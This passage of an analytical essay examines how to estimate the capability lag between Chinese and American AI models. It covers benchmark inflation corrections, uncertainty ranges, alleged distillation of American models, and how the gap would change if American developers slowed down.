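The formula assumes that points convert to months at a steady rate. Epoch AI's figures for January to May 2026 do not fit that assumption well. At 14 points a year, the average open-weight gap of eight points would mean a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch AI estimated four.

Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch's generous rule for when an open model has caught up. Strict matching, which requires a higher main estimate, gave a lag of six months. Rounding could account for much of the rest, since a 7.5-point gap would correspond to 6.4 months.

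Uneven jumps can also change individual lags by months. GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, had an ECI of 149.94 in Epoch's May data, just below GPT-5's 150. Under strict matching, its lag was therefore eight months, counted from GPT-5's release. In the September data, GLM-5.1's score had risen to 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so its lag counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release and fell to 4.6 months. The 0.9-point rise, equivalent to less than a month on the trend line, shortened the lag by more than three months.

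A change in the frontier's speed could produce a similar mismatch, but it explains little of the one in May. In the May data, which produced the eight-point figure, the frontier gained 5.9 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of 14 a year. In the September data, the same two models are 8.6 points apart, a rate of 20 a year, at which eight points would take less than five months. Dividing points from one version of the index by a speed from another can therefore give a misleading number of months.

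Epoch AI's earlier estimate is a stronger example of the same point. In October 2025, Epoch reported an average lag of three months and a gap of about seven points, which it compared to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those models came out less than four months apart, so the two figures were roughly consistent at the time. In the September 2026 data, o3 and GPT-5 are 2.9 points apart. Dividing the old seven points by today's rate of 14 points a year would give a lag of six months for a gap that the frontier had crossed in under four.

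The 2.6-month inflation correction should be added to a lag measured by strict matching, raising that lag from six months to 8.6. Epoch's four-month lag uses a looser rule that counts open models as matching even when they score about two points lower. Adding the correction to that lag gives 6.6 months, barely more than strict matching gives before any correction.

For a single model, subtracting the discount and looking up the actual releases is better than using the average speed. The table applies this method to five Chinese models, using Epoch's September scores and the same assumed three-point discount. Each lag is measured in days from the release of the first frontier model that scored higher. The average-speed formula would add 78 days in every row.

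| Model | ECI | Raw lag | Lag after a three-point discount | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 133 | 217 | 84 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 150 | 234 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 189 | 268 | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 210 | 313 | 103 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 149.2 | 260 | 373 | 113 |

The formula works well for the three strongest models but falls short for the other two. The frontier reached those two models' discounted scores in the spring and summer of 2025, when it took 113 days to gain the 2.9 points between o3 and GPT-5, a rate of about nine points a year.

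Smaller discounts lengthen the lag unevenly. Taking one point off K3 adds no days, because GPT-5.4 Pro is still the first model above it. Taking off two points adds 28 days, and three points adds 84. A discount based on a single test is far too imprecise to distinguish between one, two and three points, so the formula's smoother estimates of 26, 52 and 78 days better reflect what the analyst knows, even though the lag measured from real releases moves in jumps.

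### Adding months or multiplying

A public lag can be roughly corrected without using benchmark points, either by adding four months or by multiplying by 1.8. Both rules fit the WeirdML study's figures of five and nine months, and one pair of numbers isn't enough to choose between them. Their results diverge quickly for lags much shorter or longer than five months. A lag of 1.4 months, about what K3 had on the Artificial Analysis index, becomes 5.4 months by adding and 2.5 by multiplying. The 14-month lag of May 2024 becomes 18 months by adding and 25 by multiplying.

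Both rules can fail when the frontier speeds up, which has already happened once. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced six points a year before reasoning models and has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024.

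As an example with invented gaps, suppose an analyst worked out the rules in the slow period, when the frontier was gaining six points a year. The trailing group's published scores were 2.5 points behind and net inflation was three points, so the raw lag was five months and the corrected lag was 11. The two rules were therefore to add six months to the raw lag or to multiply it by 2.2. The frontier then speeds up to 14 points a year while net inflation stays at three points. The table gives the lags in months for three possible situations after the change.

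| Situation at 14 points a year | Raw lag | Correct lag | Adding 6 | Multiplying by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published gap still 2.5 points | 2.1 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Raw lag still 5 months | 5.0 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Published scores level | 0 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 0 |

Adding a fixed number of months gives the wrong answer in every row, because three points now equal 2.6 months of progress instead of six. Multiplying the raw lag works when the published gap stays the same in points, because a faster frontier then shortens the raw lag and the correction in proportion. It gives the wrong answer when the raw lag stays the same in months. When the trailing group seems to have caught up, which is when a correction matters most, multiplying makes no correction at all because doubling a lag of zero gives zero.

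It is therefore safer to keep net inflation in points and convert it to months at the end, using the rate at which frontier scores rose across the range the discount covers. This still assumes that net inflation in points stays about the same, which nobody has established. Developers who train harder on public tests could raise it within one generation of models.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

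A corrected lag is uncertain because the trailing model's score, the frontier's scores and speed, and net inflation are all uncertain. Speed matters least. If the frontier gained 12 or 16 points a year instead of 14, the assumed three points of inflation would add 3.0 or 2.3 months instead of 2.6.

Net inflation matters much more. Suppose an analyst believes K3's net inflation is three points, with a 90% range from zero to six. Epoch's 90% range for K3's ECI is about 2.5 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is √(2.5² + 3²) = 3.9 points, or 3.3 months. The corrected lag is then 7.7 months, with a range of about 4.3 to 11. Adding the two errors directly would give a range of roughly 3 to 12 months, which is too wide because both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes in the same direction.

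That shortcut ignores the uncertainty in the frontier's own scores and the jumps between releases. A fuller method is to repeat the whole calculation many times. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this for a capability-adjusted price index of AI services, which also depends on estimated abilities. It computes the index once for each random draw of the models' abilities and then combines the results.

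To estimate a range for a lag, the analyst would take one draw of every model's score from Epoch's fit, draw a value for net inflation from its plausible range, subtract it from the trailing model's score, and look up when American models reached the adjusted score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the lags is the range to report. The scores for both sides should come from the same draw, so that an error that moves the trailing model and its American match together cancels, as shared inflation does.

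Noisy estimates of net inflation need one more adjustment, because the most extreme ones are usually extreme partly by luck. *The Price of Intelligence* pulls imprecise ability estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month, and an analyst can treat inflation the same way. Suppose a model's measured net inflation is six points with a standard error of three, while true inflation among similar models averages two points with a standard deviation of about two. The measurement gets a weight of 2² ÷ (2² + 3²) = 0.31, so the adjusted estimate is 2 + 0.31 × (6 − 2), or about 3.2 points. This reduces the lag correction from 5.1 months to 2.8.

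## Choosing which lag to report

A corrected lag on a general index averages over dozens of skills. Most people who ask how far behind Chinese models are need a different number, and which one depends on the decision they are making.

### Matching the lag to the decision

A company choosing a model needs to know the lag on the kind of work it does. Ameya Kanitkar, a cofounder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, finds that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). If every task costs about the same on a given model, a company that gave those tasks to a Chinese model and the rest to an American one would pay 40% of what it would pay to use the American model for everything (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25).

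A general lag of five or seven months doesn't help the company sort its tasks. The company would do better to collect a few dozen jobs that its staff have already finished and checked, and run them on the Chinese model and on several American models from the past year. The lag on that work is the time between the release of the oldest American model that does as well as the Chinese one and the release of the Chinese model. It doesn't need correcting for leaked questions, because the developers have never seen the company's jobs.

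A security planner needs the lag in the dangerous skill, measured from the day any model first had it to the day anyone could download a model that did. For cyber attacks, published estimates range from about four to seven months. In October, Lambert (2026) judged in *Interconnects* that GLM-5.3 had by all measures crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming in April.

Planners should usually prepare for the short end of the range. A utility that needs five months to replace vulnerable software is safe if the lag is seven months, but exposed for a month if it is four. Planners should therefore be slow to apply an inflation correction that lengthens the lag. Such a correction needs evidence from the skill in question, and for hacking, GLM 5.1's strong results on unpublished tests are evidence against it. Even an accurate estimate of the cyber lag does not forecast damage. Lambert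 first argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos Preview leaked, but was less sure after a wave of serious software flaws emerged in October.

A forecaster needs the forward-looking lag, such as one analyst's estimate that Chinese developers would take 8.7 to 14.4 months to match Mythos Preview. These forecasts depend heavily on the trend continuing, and an earlier trend on Epoch's index did not last. China trailed by 26 points on that index in September 2023 and by three in January 2025, according to approximate readings in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. Extending that line would have put China in the lead about two months later, but by November 2025 the gap was nine points.

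Headlines often confuse forecasts with measurements. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation. That figure is a forecast, so it shouldn't be quoted as today's lag.

### Why an inflation correction leaves distillation in

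Someone weighing limits on distillation needs the lag there would be without it. It is tempting to think that correcting for inflation gives that number, since distillation is one cause of inflation. But a published score has three parts:

published score = home-grown ability + distilled ability + inflation

The correction removes only the third, because distilled skills work on new problems too.

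Subtracting the distilled ability as well would overcorrect, because a developer that lost access to American models would spend its time and money on something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a published ECI of 157, of which three points are inflation and five came from distillation. Its corrected score is 154. If the developer could have regained three of the five points by other means, the model would have scored 152 without distillation, not 149. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, losing access would have set the developer back 1.7 months, not 4.3. The argument about distillation is largely about how much it contributes and how much of that contribution a developer could replace.

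### The alleged scale of distillation

SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, all by Anthropic's count.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the total, apparently because Anthropic rounded its February figure for the last three companies down to 16 million. SCSP calls the counts allegations that nobody has independently verified, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

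In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described systems that spread millions of requests over many accounts and platforms. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's "scientific and technological self-reliance". The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations in similar terms, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

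If the counts are right, the volume is large. Interconnects estimated in February that MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, Alibaba's would total 290 to 720 billion. By comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. But DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude is tiny, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on V4. The accusation about Claude therefore does little to explain V4, the Chinese model whose lag has caused the most argument.

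### How much of China's progress it explains

CNAS infers the importance of distillation from how companies behave. Chinese AI firms compete fiercely and are unlikely to maintain networks of thousands of fake accounts without some benefit. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. China also has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere. This is decent evidence that distillation is worth its cost. But distillation costs very little compared with training a model from scratch, so it could be well worth doing even if it accounts for only a small part of a model's performance.

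Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) tries to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It then examines the Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba into which DeepSeek distilled R1. To match their scores without distillation, a developer would have needed several times more computing power for pretraining in the case of GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times more in the case of the MATH benchmark. The essay treats this mismatch as suspicious. Inflation may explain part of it, since Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 model had memorised much of a set of MATH problems. Based on broader evidence, the essay's weak guess is that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

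A "several-fold" saving in computing power can correspond to a wide range of months. If, for illustration, the frontier's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a developer that needs m times less of it gains log₁₀(m) years, which is 3.6 months for a twofold saving and 8.4 months for a fivefold one. This calculation also assumes that computing power is the developer's only constraint.

The sceptics' main argument, which Lambert makes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is that distillation helps mainly in early post-training, when a model learns from examples of good answers. A long stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. As that stage accounts for more of the final performance, a teacher's examples account for less. Lambert gives research-level physics as an example of a new field where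 distillation could still help a lot. The best teacher is often not the strongest model, and Fable 5 came out too late to have taught GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that Chinese companies copy models because it is cheaper than paying human experts to write out solutions. Western companies spend billions of dollars on such experts, and Chinese companies could hire their own in China if they lost access to the models. DeepSeek's R1 paper also showed that reinforcement learning can produce a reasoning model without any starting examples, though less efficiently. This is the best argument that the replaceable share is large, but Zyphra distils other models too, and the researcher doesn't estimate how long the replacement would take.

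CNAS partly answers the argument about stages by pointing out that a developer can also use an American model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. Lambert replies that the number of samples was very small, that such grading is messy, and that nobody could afford to use a model like Fable for it at scale. His objection about cost holds only while prices stay high.

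Other analysts credit engineering. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers, short of chips, found ways for a model to identify which parts of a text are relevant to each other using much less computation. This doesn't rule out a large role for distillation, since a company can do both. SCSP, which wants a tougher response to distillation, also recognises real Chinese engineering gains and accepts that benchmark data cannot separate their effects from those of distillation.

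Limits on distillation would probably affect some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent developers such as Moonshot rely on distillation because they lack the data that big technology groups collect from their other businesses. Its evidence is that Anthropic had not caught any of the big groups distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign, which weakens the argument considerably.

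Lambert debated the question with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, on a September podcast, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026). Lambert's main conclusion was that both were very uncertain about where AI is heading. The policy researcher Miles Brundage has remarked that quantitative estimates of distillation's effect are missing, and none of the work above estimates that effect in months. Until such an estimate exists, an analyst should report the lag without distillation as unknown and say that it is probably longer than the corrected lag.

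### The gap if American developers slowed down

In late 2026 it became urgent to know how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some researchers and executives want American companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing the development of the most capable models to leave time for safety work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this hypothetical gap matters more for that decision than today's gap. They separate China's home-grown capabilities from those derived from America through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is comparatively fixable.

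The division matters because the derived part should slow when the American frontier does. In August, mtslive noted in *America First* that people who fear China would overtake a slower America sometimes also claim that China progresses by copying American models. If China does progress that way, being overtaken is less of a worry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is eight points behind, both sides normally gain 14 points a year, and American developers slow to four points a year. The time China needs to catch up is the gap divided by the difference between the two annual gains, which is 8 / (14 − 4) = 0.8 years.

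| Source of Chinese progress | Chinese speed (points a year) | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| All home-grown | 14 | 10 |
| Half derived from American progress | 9 | 19 |
| Half derived, and America cuts it off | 7 | 32 |
| All derived from American progress | 4 | Never |

Lag estimates for the same eight-point gap range from ten months to infinity. The second row's estimate is probably too long, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the stronger American models that already exist. The third row assumes that they would find no replacement for what they lost. Benchmark inflation also matters more under a slowdown. In the second row, three points of net inflation would add about seven months to the time China needs, compared with 2.6 months for an ordinary backward-looking lag.

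People who accept this framing still disagree about what to do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lifland (2026) says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which will be worth more as AI systems do more of the research. The US could therefore give up some of its lead as measured in months. Correcting the lag by several months in either direction would not change Lifland's conclusion, because the slowdown Lifland wants is so much longer.

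### Two common misreadings

After CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, Live in the Future's *DeepSeek Says It's 2 Months Behind GPT-5. NIST Says 8* divided the eight-month lag by two and concluded that self-selected tests overstate Chinese parity "by a factor of four". The two-month figure was CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's published scores. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, which would make the factor 1.3 to 2.7. The article also gives V4 Pro the rating that CAISI gave to Opus 4.6.

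The method would be unsound even with correct inputs. The two figures come from different sets of benchmarks, so their ratio doesn't measure inflation, and it describes only one model. Multiplying K3's raw lag of 5.1 months by four would place K3 level with the frontier of November 2024, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a weaker model than K3 on Epoch's index, was about as good as an American model from December 2025.

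The opposite mistake is to treat one strong leaderboard result as evidence that the gap has closed. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum user noted that Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above the two-month-older Opus 4.6, and concluded that the gap was under two months. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite, K2.6 matched the older Opus 4.5, which put the lag at 4.8 months.

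A reply put the true gap at about six months because Anthropic had Mythos Preview in-house by February. The warning about unreleased models is fair, but this estimate measures a different lag. K2.6 had not matched Mythos Preview, so the time since February is only a lower limit on how long Chinese developers would need to reach it, and doesn't show how long ago the frontier was at K2.6's level.

Moonshot's claims for K3 drew the same response in July. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire contrasted the company's claim that K3 matched Claude Fable with the joint British and American assessment, which he read as placing K3 about six months behind in cyber skills. Both can be roughly right, since K3 did win a web-design vote. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low gap of "around 3 percent".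 If that is a difference between leaderboard ratings, then like Stanford's 2.7%, it doesn't measure a lag in months.

### A checklist for published lags

- Scale: find out which benchmark or index the lag comes from, and compare it only with other lags on the same version of that scale.
- Private tests: check what share of the weight they carry. If it is close to zero, the lag is probably somewhat too short.
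- Who ran the tests: treat a developer's own scores with more caution than an outside evaluator's.
- Direction: check whether the lag is backward-looking or forward-looking.
- Dates: look for whether the count starts from announcement, release or the end of training, and whether it stops at the trailing model's release or today.
- Reference models: see which American models the analyst included, especially expensive Pro versions and models that the public cannot use.
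- Range: a single number without one is a guess. Lambert's "four to six months" for Chinese models in December reflects different ways of measuring, so the uncertainty within each method comes on top.
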